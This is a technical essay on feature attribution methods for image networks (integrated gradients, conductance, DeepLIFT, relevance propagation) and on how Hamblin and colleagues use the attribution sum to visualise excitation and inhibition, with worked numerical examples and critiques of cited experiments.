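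#### Steps and numerical error

Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. With equally spaced points ending at $h$, the example gives:

| Steps | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.95 | −4.1 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.995 | −4.01 | 2.985 |
| Exact | 4 | 3 | −4 | 3 |

With a single step, the method gives $S$. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution* cites a recommendation of 20 to 300 steps and found that its attributions converged at about 128 steps. Each step needs its own gradient, so the method takes one to two orders of magnitude more compute than $S$. It also needs a separate run for each layer, whereas one backward pass gives $S$ at every layer.

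Completeness provides a convenient check because we can compute $f(h)$ and $f(h')$ directly. If the attributions don't add up to the difference between these two values, we need more steps. Even if they do, the individual attributions may not have converged, because their errors can cancel.

With normalisation layers, the sum can be far off for any reasonable number of steps. Take the earlier feature $h_1/\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$ at $(3, 4)$, with the usual small constant, say $10^{-6}$, added under the root. The feature rises from 0 at the zero baseline to 0.6 at $(3, 4)$, but nearly all of the rise happens in the first thousandth of the path. After that, scaling the activations barely changes the feature. With 100 equally spaced steps, the attributions add up to about 0.0003 instead of 0.6. Freezing the denominator avoids this, as does using a baseline that isn't a scaled-down copy of the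 activations.

#### Choosing the baseline

To account for the full 4.2, we need a baseline where the feature is zero, such as $(0, 0, 0.567)$ in the small network. Integrated gradients from there gives $(3.93, 2.43, -2.15)$, which adds up to 4.2. But the third unit's inhibition drops from 4 to 2.15 because more than half of that unit's activation is now part of the baseline, so the attributions leave out some of the inhibition we wanted to measure.

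A zero baseline can miss the effect of a silent unit, because any unit with zero activation gets zero credit. For the linear feature $2h_1 + h_2 - 3h_3$, suppose the third unit is normally at 2 but is at 0 on this image. It gets no credit with a zero baseline, but with its usual value as the baseline it gets $-3 \times (0 - 2) = 6$, so the missing inhibition counts as excitation. The right baseline depends on whether we are asking what drives the feature on this image or why the feature is higher than usual.

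Wang and colleagues list other baselines for images, including blurred images, random pixels and the image farthest from the current one, and conclude that each has advantages and disadvantages. Expected gradients averages over many baselines instead of choosing one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. This needs enough samples, because the sum isn't reliable with only one random baseline and one gradient.

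The straight-line path is also a choice. Several theorems show that it is the only path that satisfies a given list of axioms, but Sarpong and Commey note that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Conductance: letting the input choose the path

A straight line through a hidden layer can pass through combinations of activations that no image would produce. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) instead draw the line through input space, from a baseline image to the real one. They measure how much of the change in the output flows through each hidden unit, and call this the unit's conductance.

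Their formula adds up a separate integral for every pixel. They had to write custom gradient operators for it, and it scaled so badly that they limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that the sum over pixels collapses. By the chain rule, it is just the rate at which the hidden unit changes as the image changes:

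$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\, \frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the position between the two images. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients at the hidden layer, along whatever curve the activations trace. To compute it, we take small steps in the image, multiply each unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the last step, and add up the products.

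The curve affects each unit's share of the sum. Suppose that, as the image brightens, the third unit in the small network rises from 0 to 1 before the other two start to change. The attributions become $(3.5, 2, -2.5)$ instead of $(4, 3, -4)$. They still add up to 3 because the endpoints are the same.

Conductances add up to the same total at every hidden layer, which is the feature's value on the image minus its value on the baseline image. With a zero baseline in each layer, however, the total changes from one layer to the next. For example, in the network that copies $x$ by computing $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x)$ and $f = 10 - u$, $u$ is 7 at $x = 3$, and a straight path from $u = 0$ gives it an attribution of −7. But an input of zero produces $u = 10$. As the input rises from 0 to 3, $u$ falls from 10 to 7 and gets a conductance of +3, which matches the output.

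The drawback of conductance is that it depends on an input baseline, such as a black image, and on how the early layers respond to that baseline. A straight path within the hidden layer isolates the computation between the two layers, which is closer to what layer-to-feature attribution is meant to study.

### Passing the value down layer by layer

DeepLIFT gets an exact sum without an integral. At each nonlinearity its Rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio of changes from the reference:

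$$m = \frac{\Delta \text{output}}{\Delta \text{input}} .$$

For the third hidden unit of the small network, the weighted sum is −1 at the zero reference and 2 at $h$. The ReLU's output rises by 2 while its input rises by 3, so the ratio is 2/3. The first hidden unit has a ratio of 1, and the second doesn't change, so it contributes nothing. The third unit's effect on $f$ is $-1.5$, and its weights on $h_2$ and $h_3$ are 1 and 2. The coefficients are therefore $2 \times 2 - 1.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 3$ for $h_2$ and $-2 - 1.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = -4$ for $h_3$, and the attributions are again $(4, 3, -4)$. Biases cancel when we subtract the reference, so they affect the result only through the ratios and the 1.2 that remains at the reference.

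The rule also removes the jump in attribution at a ReLU's threshold. For the unit with bias −10, Shrikumar and colleagues show that an input slightly above 10 gets an attribution equal to the unit's small output.

With one hidden layer, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly, because the ratio is the ReLU's average slope along a straight path. With more layers they can differ, because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, the chain rule doesn't hold for average slopes. Consider

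$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1\bigr)$$

at $x = (2, 1)$, where $f = 1$. Both ratios are 1/2, so DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a share of $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and $x_2$ the other half. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, because both ReLUs are on only for the last third of the path. In practice, Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation to integrated gradients most of the time.

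DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can fail to give an exact sum when a network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which equals 1 at $(2, 1)$. The Rescale rule gives each input a share of 1, for a total of 2, while integrated gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, which violates a requirement called implementation invariance.

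Layer-wise relevance propagation works without a reference. In the common version, $\epsilon$-LRP, a unit $j$ with relevance $r_j$ passes to unit $i$ below it the share

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ji}\, h_i}{\sum_{k} w_{jk}\, h_k + b_j}\; r_j ,$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. In the small network, the first and third hidden units receive 7 and −3 of the 4.2. The third has incoming terms of 1 and 2 and a bias of −1, which add up to 2. So $h_2$ gets $-3 \times \tfrac12 = -1.5$, $h_3$ gets −3, and the bias takes the remaining +1.5. When we add the shares from the first hidden unit, the result is $(4, 2.5, -5)$, which is $S$. This is the equivalence that Ancona and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, and it means that this version of the rule closes nothing. The biases still hold 2.7.

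We could leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the units absorb its share. The attributions become $(4.9, 3.85, -4.55)$ and add up to 4.2, with no baseline. But the shares can become misleadingly large when a unit's incoming terms nearly cancel. With terms of 3 and −2.9 and a bias of 1, the output is 1.1 and the shares are 33 and −31.9. Anyone reading these as excitation and inhibition would see a strong conflict in a unit whose output comes mostly from its bias.

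Here are the results for the small network together:

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Missing from 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$, or $\epsilon$-LRP | 4 | 2.5 | −5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 4 | 3 | −4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Conductance, third unit moving first | 3.5 | 2 | −2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with $f = 0$ | 3.93 | 2.43 | −2.15 | 4.2 | 0 |
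| Relevance propagation, biases absorbed | 4.9 | 3.85 | −4.55 | 4.2 | 0 |

In each of the last two rows, the attributions add up to the feature's whole value, but the inhibition attributed to the third unit is more than twice as large in one row as in the other.

### The price of completeness

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable, because in general no attribution map with one number per input coordinate can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence requires the map to be the same for every input in a region where the same ReLUs are on, as the gradient is. Completeness, in their loose sense, requires only that some formula recover the output from the map and the input. Bias-free networks are an exception, since multiplying the gradient by the activations and summing gives the output.

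The argument relies on counting parameters. An affine function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, but the map has only $D$ numbers, so two different functions must share the same map. The formula would then return the same output for both at every input in the region, which is impossible because two different affine functions can't agree throughout a region. This assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights, since a discontinuous code could pack $D + 1$ numbers into $D$. A baseline doesn't help unless it lies in the same region as the input.

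Methods that are complete must therefore give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Here are the attributions at three points in the second region, with a zero baseline:

| Point | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Function's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (4.5, 1.5) | 6 |
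| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (6, 2) | 8 |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (12, 4) | 16 |

Integrated gradients ranks the second input higher at (1.5, 1.5) and the first input higher at (4, 4), although the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive because the output is always more sensitive to the first input.

Their example is less damning than it looks. They set the function to 0 everywhere else, which no ReLU network can do exactly, but this one matches it in both regions:

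$$x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \;+\; 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) .$$

It is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. At (1.5, 1.5) the first part equals 2.5 and the second 3.5, and integrated gradients gives the same values. A result in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* implies that any method that is linear, sensitive and complete relative to the zero baseline must give these shares. So integrated gradients correctly measures how much each input has added since the baseline, which is a different quantity from the effect of a small change at this point, which the gradient correctly gives.

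Gradient times input also adds up exactly in this table, because the biases cancel in both regions. Two methods can both have a gap of zero and still rank the inputs differently.

### Which shares best predict the effect of removing units?

Completeness guarantees only that resetting every unit to the baseline changes the feature by the sum of the attributions. It doesn't guarantee anything about resetting just some of the units, and experiments on that have had conflicting results.

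Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off single filters in GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet images and compared the drop in the top logit with each filter's attribution. Gradient times activation, which isn't complete, correlated better with the drop (0.92) than conductance did (0.79). They had expected this, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance was better at choosing filters that identify a class. In four tasks with five classes each, classifiers that used only the top five filters averaged 69% accuracy with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%.

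Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje removed more at once. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons that differed most from the reference. In the second convolutional layer, the average error in predicting the change was about 255 for both integrated gradients and the gradient times the difference from the reference, so averaging along a path did not reduce the error. DeepLIFT's error was 146 with its default settings, which add a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and integrated gradients with 10 steps took 564, although better batching would narrow the difference. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against relying on the plain gradient elsewhere, because it fails when a network saturates.

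The closest test to layer-to-feature attribution comes from Kim, Han and Kwak (2026). In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, they studied how concepts in one layer of ResNet-50 affect concepts in a later layer, where a concept is a direction in activation space found by clustering. They rebuilt the earlier layer from its concepts, then deleted or inserted those concepts in order of their attribution to a later one. Over 100 ImageNet images, integrated gradients gave the steepest fall under deletion and the fastest rise under insertion, ahead of gradient times input, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, a method based on Shapley's payments. Inserting only the positively attributed concepts sometimes activated the target more strongly than inserting all of them, as we would expect if the others inhibit it.

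But Kim and colleagues attribute an alignment score based on cosine similarity, not the feature's raw value. The score compares the direction of the later layer's activations with the concept and ignores their size. This may have put gradient times input at a disadvantage because, as with normalisation, its attributions to a cosine add up to zero in a network without biases, whatever the cosine is. The rebuilt activations were also rough, with relative errors of 37% to 69% in the layers for which the paper reports them. The result is good evidence for using integrated gradients to rank concepts by their effect on the direction of a later layer's activations, but a test on the raw value could come out differently.

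## How do visualisations use the sum?

An image classifier's banana detector should stay off when the picture shows a duck's bill, even though the two look alike. Hamblin and colleagues study what keeps a feature off in such cases, using attributions to find the images. They split the attribution sum into excitation and inhibition, pick images in which both are large, and turn the attributions into heatmaps and synthetic pictures. Only some of these steps require the sum to match the feature's value.

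### Why the most inhibiting images don't help

Researchers often learn what a feature detects by collecting the images that give it the highest values. Collecting the images with the lowest values is a poor way to study inhibition, because the ReLU discards how far a feature is below zero, so negative weights can't be there to push it as low as possible. These weights must do something useful, since they are a slight majority in the ImageNet models that Hamblin and colleagues examined.

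The lowest-scoring images are also hard to interpret. In the first layer of InceptionV1, they look roughly like the highest-scoring ones with the colours reversed, so orange above black becomes black above orange. In late layers, the two sets seem unrelated.

Hamblin and colleagues tested this impression on 48 people, using 15 features from each of three layers: Conv2d0 (the first), Mixed4a and Mixed5a. Each feature was a direction found by clustering the layer's activations. In every trial, participants saw six image crops that strongly excite the feature, then nine new crops. One of the nine excited the feature most, one inhibited it most, and the other seven had moderate values. Participants tried to pick the exciting crop first and then the inhibiting one. The seven moderate crops all strongly activated the layer as a whole, so participants could not rule them out as empty background.

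People identified the exciting crop well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting crop in the first layer than in the two later ones (p ≈ 0.00001). This supports the idea that people can imagine the opposite of a simple pattern of colours and edges but not of a complex feature. The data cover only three layers from one network, so we can't tell where the change occurs.

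A later experiment suggests that inhibiting images still carry a little information. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people the images that activate a feature least, along with images from the middle of its range instead of those that activate it most. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the feature strongly. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, an image transformer, when guessing would give 50%. They could sometimes rule out one image by working out what the feature was not about.

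### Excitation and inhibition as two totals

Hamblin and colleagues study inhibition in images that also excite the feature. There, negative weights have an obvious job, because without them the feature would switch on by mistake. To find such images, they add up the positive and negative entries of the attribution vector separately:

$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(S_i, 0), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(-S_i, 0) .$$

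The attribution sum is $E = E^+ - E^-$. If $g$ is the gap, the feature's value is exactly

$$f = E^+ - E^- + g .$$

In the earlier linear example, the attributions were 6, 1 and −6, so $E^+ = 7$, $E^- = 6$ and $f = 1$. The feature would have the same value on an image with an excitation of 1 and no inhibition, even though the attributions would be very different.

We can show the difference by plotting each image as a point, with $E^+$ on one axis and $E^-$ on the other. Hamblin and colleagues did this for mixed3b:379, the curve detector in InceptionV1, with attributions to the preceding layer. They used the ImageNet validation images and took the feature's value at the centre of each activation map. They coloured each point by $f$ and drew diagonal lines of constant $E$ on the same colour scale. The colours of the points and lines agree well, so a point's position gives a good estimate of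 the feature's value.

| Part of the plot | $E^+$ | $E^-$ | Typical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exciting | Large | Small | A curve at the preferred orientation |
| Most inhibiting | Small | Large | A curve at an opposing orientation |
| Near the origin | Near 0 | Near 0 | A patch of uniform colour |
| Tense | Large | Large | A mixture of exciting and inhibiting patterns |

The inhibiting images make sense for this feature. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Curve Detectors* that the feature's lowest values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. They also found that its average value before the ReLU is about −200 and it switches on in only 11% of cases.

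A uniform patch and a tense image can have the same $f$, but the two totals distinguish them. The patch is also a simple check on completeness, because when all the attributions are zero, $f$ equals the gap.

### How a gap changes the plot

If the gap is 2.7, an image with $f = 0$ has $E^+ - E^- = -2.7$, so its inhibition is larger than its excitation. This hardly matters if excitation is 100 and inhibition is 102.7, but if they are 1 and 3.7, it would be wrong to call the image balanced.

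The opposite mistake is possible too. In the small ReLU network from earlier, $S = (4, 2.5, -5)$, so the excitation is 6.5 and the inhibition is 5. On the plot this looks like a fairly tense image with a value near 1.5, but the feature's actual value is 4.2.

A constant gap is easy to correct, because all images with $f = 0$ still lie on one line, parallel to the diagonal where $E^+ = E^-$. If the gap varies, images at the same position can have different values, and no single line separates images where the feature is active from images where it isn't.

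The gap is constant if only a convolution lies between the earlier layer and the feature. A convolution is a weighted sum that the network repeats at every position. Cammarata and colleagues, for example, treat the curve detector's value before the ReLU as a linear function of mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, and compute the attributions as activations times weights.

The actual network has one more step. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, explain that some units in mixed3b belong to a branch with two convolutions. The first combines the channels of mixed3a (a channel is the set of units that apply the same filter at different positions) into a much smaller number. The result passes through a ReLU and then a second convolution, over a 5-by-5 window. Olah and colleagues usually multiply the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU weren't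 there. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that this branch contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related features, although it has only 96 of the 480 units. The curve detector therefore receives its input from mixed3a through this extra ReLU.

For attributions to mixed3a, the bias formula gives

$$f - E = b + \sum_{(c,p)\ \text{on}} w_{c,p}\, b_c ,$$

where $b$ is the feature's own bias, $b_c$ is the bias of channel $c$ in the first convolution, and $w_{c,p}$ is the weight from that channel at position $p$ in the window. The sum includes only the channels and positions where the ReLU is on, so the gap can differ between images.

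Suppose a channel has a bias of 2 and weights of +1 at 10 of the 25 positions and −1 at the other 15. If the channel is on everywhere, it adds $2 \times (10 - 15) = -10$ to the gap. If it's on only at the 10 positions with positive weights, it adds 20.

The gap would be constant if we attributed to the small layer between the two convolutions. Hamblin and colleagues say only that they used the preceding layer, which could mean either one. The matching colours in their plot suggest that any variation in the gap is small compared with the range of $f$, but the correlations they report are for logits, not for this feature.

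### Selecting tense images

To find the most tense images for a feature, Hamblin and colleagues take the ten images with the largest $L^1$ norm of $S$, which is the total size of all its entries, $E^+ + E^-$. They consider only images where the feature's value is slightly below zero. The printed condition is $0.5\sigma < f < 0$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $f$ across images. No number can satisfy this, since $\sigma$ is positive, so a minus sign is almost certainly missing:

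$$-0.5\,\sigma < f < 0 .$$

Under the corrected condition, the feature is off but not far from switching on. Hamblin and colleagues say this ensures a balance between excitation and inhibition, but that is true only if the gap is small compared with total excitation and total inhibition.

The balance can also be quite loose. If the curve detector's values were normally distributed, an average of −200 and an activation rate of 11% would imply a standard deviation of about 163. Values from about −80 to 0 would then meet the condition, so inhibition could exceed excitation by 80 even with no gap. This estimate is rough because Cammarata and colleagues found that the positive values follow an exponential distribution.

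### Heatmaps with two signs

In a convolutional layer, every attribution belongs to a channel and a position. We can turn the attributions into heatmaps by adding up the channels at each position, keeping excitation and inhibition apart:

$$\varphi^+_p = \sum_c \max(S_{c,p}, 0), \qquad \varphi^-_p = \sum_c \max(-S_{c,p}, 0) .$$

The values of $\varphi^+$ over all positions add up to $E^+$, and those of $\varphi^-$ to $E^-$. Hamblin and colleagues enlarge the two maps to the size of the image and combine them in one picture. Red marks excitation, blue marks inhibition, and green marks places with both.

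It matters that they separate the signs before adding up the channels. Consider two images, each with two positions and two channels:

| | Image A, left | Image A, right | Image B, left | Image B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| $\varphi^+$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $\varphi^-$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Both images have an excitation of 5 and an inhibition of 5, so they are at the same point on the plot. In image A, the two cancel across different places, so the heatmap is red on the left and blue on the right. In image B, two channels cancel at the same place on the left, which the heatmap shows in green. A plain sum over channels would leave the whole map blank.

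The curve detector has tense images of both kinds. Hamblin and colleagues found cancellation between places by looking for images in which $\varphi^+ - \varphi^-$ is below the 1st percentile at one position and above the 99th at another. These images are easy to understand because one curve excites the feature and another, elsewhere, inhibits it. For cancellation between channels, they required both $\varphi^+$ and $\varphi^-$ to be above the 99th percentile at the same position. The heatmap is much less helpful for these images because it marks a single region as the source of both effects.

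The colours also depend on how we scale the maps. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, warns against scaling each heatmap by its own largest value, because an image without the feature can then look as bright as one full of it. Hamblin and colleagues use one scale for all images, so a uniform patch of colour correctly gets an empty map.

### Turning attributions into pictures

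When two channels cancel at the same place, we need to know what each detects. Hamblin and colleagues therefore generate one picture of the patterns that excite the feature in a given image and another of those that inhibit it. They build on Cammarata and colleagues, who visualised attributions to the curve detector in 2020. One version used the attributions' absolute values to show excitation and inhibition together.

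The method changes an image step by step until its activations in the earlier layer resemble a target. One picture uses the positive part of $S$ as the target, and the other uses the size of the negative part. Hamblin and colleagues call the process inversion if it starts from random noise, and accentuation if it starts from the original photograph, because it then exaggerates patterns already there.

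To measure the resemblance between activations $h$ and a target $T$, they multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal{L} = (h \cdot T)\left(\frac{h \cdot T}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}\right)^{p} .$$

For example, let the target be (3, 4) and $p$ be 2:

| Activations | Dot product | Cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
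| (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The dot product alone would favour the first row, which is large but points in the wrong direction. The cosine alone can't separate the last two rows, although the activations in the second are very weak. The combined score is highest for activations that are both strong and in the right direction.

Without further constraints, this kind of optimisation tends to produce noise. To counter this, Hamblin and colleagues use MACO, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. MACO represents an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural images and lets the optimiser change only the waves' positions, or phases. Fel and colleagues chose this because people recognise objects mainly by phase. During optimisation, the image is also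 randomly cropped and noise is added, so that the result doesn't depend on a few exact pixel values. Finally, regions where the gradients stayed small throughout become transparent.

#### Do the pictures affect the feature?

The optimiser uses only activations in the earlier layer, not the feature's value, so Hamblin and colleagues checked whether the pictures excite or inhibit the feature as intended. They took 20 random units from each of five layers of InceptionV1 and inverted the attributions of 10 tense images per unit. The inversions of positive attributions raised the unit's value, and those of negative attributions lowered it.

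In the linear case, this result follows from the algebra. For $f = 2h_1 + h_2 - 3h_3$, the attributions of 6, 1 and −6 give two targets, (6, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 6), at which the feature's value is 13 and −18. In general, a unit's attribution is $w_i h_i$, so using the positive attributions as activations adds $w_i \times w_i h_i = w_i^2 h_i$ for each exciting unit, which can't be negative. Using the size of the negative attributions subtracts $w_i^2 h_i$ for each inhibiting unit.

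The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the optimiser can find images that come close enough to these targets. This is worth checking because most combinations of activations may not correspond to any image. But the experiment isn't evidence that the attributions add up to $f$, or that people will interpret the pictures correctly.

Inversion also hides how strong an effect is. Multiplying a target by 100 multiplies every image's score by 100, so the best image stays the same. An inhibition of 0.01 can therefore produce as vivid a picture as an inhibition of 100. Choosing images with large totals avoids this problem, and the heatmap's common scale helps reveal it.

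### The attribution atlas

Hamblin and colleagues use an attribution atlas to show all the main ways in which images excite or inhibit a feature. Their atlas adapts the activation atlas, an earlier method for mapping the activations of a whole layer.

Hamblin and colleagues first compute $S$ for 100,000 ImageNet training images and keep the 10,000 whose $S$ has the largest $L^2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which removes images that hardly affect the feature. They got more varied atlases with the $L^2$ norm than with the $L^1$ norm, which favours attributions spread over many units. For example, (3, 3, 3, 3) has a larger $L^1$ norm than (10, 0, 0, 0), 12 compared with 10, but a smaller $L^2$ norm, 6 compared with 10. They suspect that superposition causes many of the spread-out attributions.

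Next, they use UMAP, an algorithm that arranges long vectors on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. Two images are neighbours if they affect the feature through similar units, even if the images don't look alike. They lay a grid over the map, average the attribution vectors in each cell, and invert the average to get one small picture per cell. The inversion's target is the absolute value of the average, so a single picture can show both exciting and inhibiting patterns.

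Averaging could cancel attributions of opposite signs. This can't happen when one convolution separates the layer from the feature, because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each unit's attribution has the sign of its weight. With more ReLUs in between, a unit can excite the feature in one image and inhibit it in another, and the average may hide both effects.

Finally, they run each small picture through the network and colour its border by the feature's value. The value for this synthetic picture can differ from the value for the photographs it is based on. In the linear example, $f$ is 1 for the original activations, but the absolute attributions are (6, 1, 6), and using them as activations gives $12 + 1 - 18 = -5$. The border would suggest strong inhibition in a cell where the feature was slightly positive.

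Hamblin and colleagues find the atlas particularly useful for understanding negative weights. When they generated an image to inhibit unit 9 of mixed3b as much as possible, the result suggested that low frequencies (smooth, gradual changes in brightness) inhibit the unit. In the atlas, the same inhibition appears alongside excitation, in regions where the unit responds only moderately. They conclude that the negative weights keep the unit from responding too strongly to the images in those regions.

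### Which steps need completeness?

Completeness matters whenever we treat the difference between excitation and inhibition as the feature's value. The other steps use the attributions without comparing their sum to $f$.

| Step | What it uses | Does $E$ need to match $f$? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading $f$ from the plot | $E^+ - E^-$ | Yes, or the gap must be known |
| Calling an image balanced | $E^+ - E^-$ and $f$ | Yes, compared with the size of the totals |
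| Ranking images by attribution | The norm of $S$ | No |
| Drawing a heatmap | The entries of $S$ at each position | No |
| Inversion and accentuation | The direction of each part of $S$ | No |
| Arranging the atlas | Similarity between attribution vectors | No |
| Colouring the atlas borders | $f$, computed directly | No |

A tense image can therefore have a useful heatmap and inversions even if the gap is large. But we can't then claim that the two effects cancel, since a bias may be keeping the feature off. The pictures can also be misleading when the gap is zero, because they depend on how the total is divided among the units.

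### Do the pictures help people?

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people can recognise inhibiting images, but not whether inversions or atlases help them understand a feature. The closest evidence comes from studies of feature visualisation, which uses the same kind of optimisation to make an image that strongly activates a feature.

Early results for optimised images were discouraging. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered different parts of a photograph with a square in the average colour of the pixels it hid, and asked people which version would activate a unit of InceptionV1 more. People were right 68% of the time with optimised images as a guide, and 60% of the time without a guide. Natural images that strongly activate the unit, or a mixture of both kinds, helped about as much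 (66% to 67%). In an earlier study by the same group, people predicted activations better from natural images than from optimised ones.

The test didn't include the branch that contains the curve detectors, and the optimised images showed what a unit responds to in general, whereas an accentuation is meant to explain a particular image. *Feature Accentuation* tested whether accentuations help with this, using images that activate a feature strongly but differ from its most typical examples. Participants saw one of these images and chose which of two similar images also activates the feature. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with typical examples and 58.4% with an accentuation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but the difference from typical examples is only 2.5 points and each average has a standard error of about 5. This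 is weak evidence that accentuating a feature helps, and the experiment didn't test accentuating the attributions to a feature.

Newer methods produce clearer pictures than MACO. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations follow a similar distribution to those of real images, and weights the activations by their relevance to the chosen unit. When 58 people rated how well the pictures matched crops that strongly activate the unit, far more of VITAL's pictures than MACO's received a 4 or 5 out of 5. This comparison favours VITAL, since it uses such crops as references when it makes the pictures. But VITAL also did better when people described pictures of whole classes in their own words, without any crops to compare them with. A better optimiser might therefore make inversions easier to read.

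More recent work combines optimised images with other explanations. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues showed people a MACO image, nine natural images that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps of where the feature responds in them. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a standard image transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a newer model trained without labels. People can clearly learn something from the whole display, but the experiment can't show how much the MACO image contributed. Confidence is not a reliable sign of understanding either. When people described the features in words in a related task, they were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate.

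A picture that people understand may still misrepresent how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified InceptionV1 so that its feature visualisations showed arbitrary images, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that in unmodified networks, optimised images and natural images of the same class mostly activate different intermediate units.

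Attribution inversion limits this problem at one layer, because its target comes from a real image's activations there, but units below that layer can still activate unnaturally. Starting from a photograph may help. *Feature Accentuation* compared activations across all layers and found that its images for a class resembled natural images of that class more closely than the natural images resembled one another. But its method penalises activations that differ too much from the original photograph's, and the formula Hamblin and colleagues give for accentuating attributions has no such penalty.

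Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that selecting real photographs with a strict activation threshold tends to yield images that barely pass it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. They instead generate realistic images with a diffusion model, making an image more likely the more strongly it activates the feature. They tested this on features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Tense-image selection also uses strict cut-offs, so we could check its stability by widening the allowed range of $f$ and seeing whether the same kinds of images remain at the top.

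## Does a complete attribution explain the feature?

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions, but there are many ways to divide that total. In the small ReLU network from earlier, $S = (4, 2.5, -5)$ adds up to 1.5. So does $(1.5, 0, 0)$, which gives all the credit to the first unit and omits the third unit's inhibition. Haddad and colleagues point out that multiplying by a constant can also correct the sum of almost any attribution. For example, an attribution that gives every unit the same share can be made complete this way.

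A single method can also produce several complete attributions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) traces an input's direct effect and its indirect effects through other inputs. It proves that the attributions add up to the same change in output no matter what depth we stop tracing the indirect effects at, so the choice of depth changes only how credit is divided between inputs.

Requiring complete attributions to also be linear, sensitive and stable narrows the choice, because they must then be close to gradient times input when the function is nearly linear. But *Feature Attribution from First Principles* considers these conditions too restrictive, partly because every method that meets them might share known flaws of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector on images.

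### Comparing the shares with the effect of removing units

We can test individual attributions by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how far the feature's value falls. In the small network, the value starts at 4.2:

| Unit set to zero | New value | Fall in value | $S$ | Integrated gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9.2 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
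| Sum | | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

$S$ is right for the second and third units but underestimates the first. Silencing the first unit lowers the feature by 4 through the first hidden unit, $u_1$. It also raises the weighted sum of the second hidden unit, $u_2$, from −1 to 1, which switches $u_2$ on and lowers the feature by another 1. The gradient does not include this second effect because $u_2$ is off at the actual activations.

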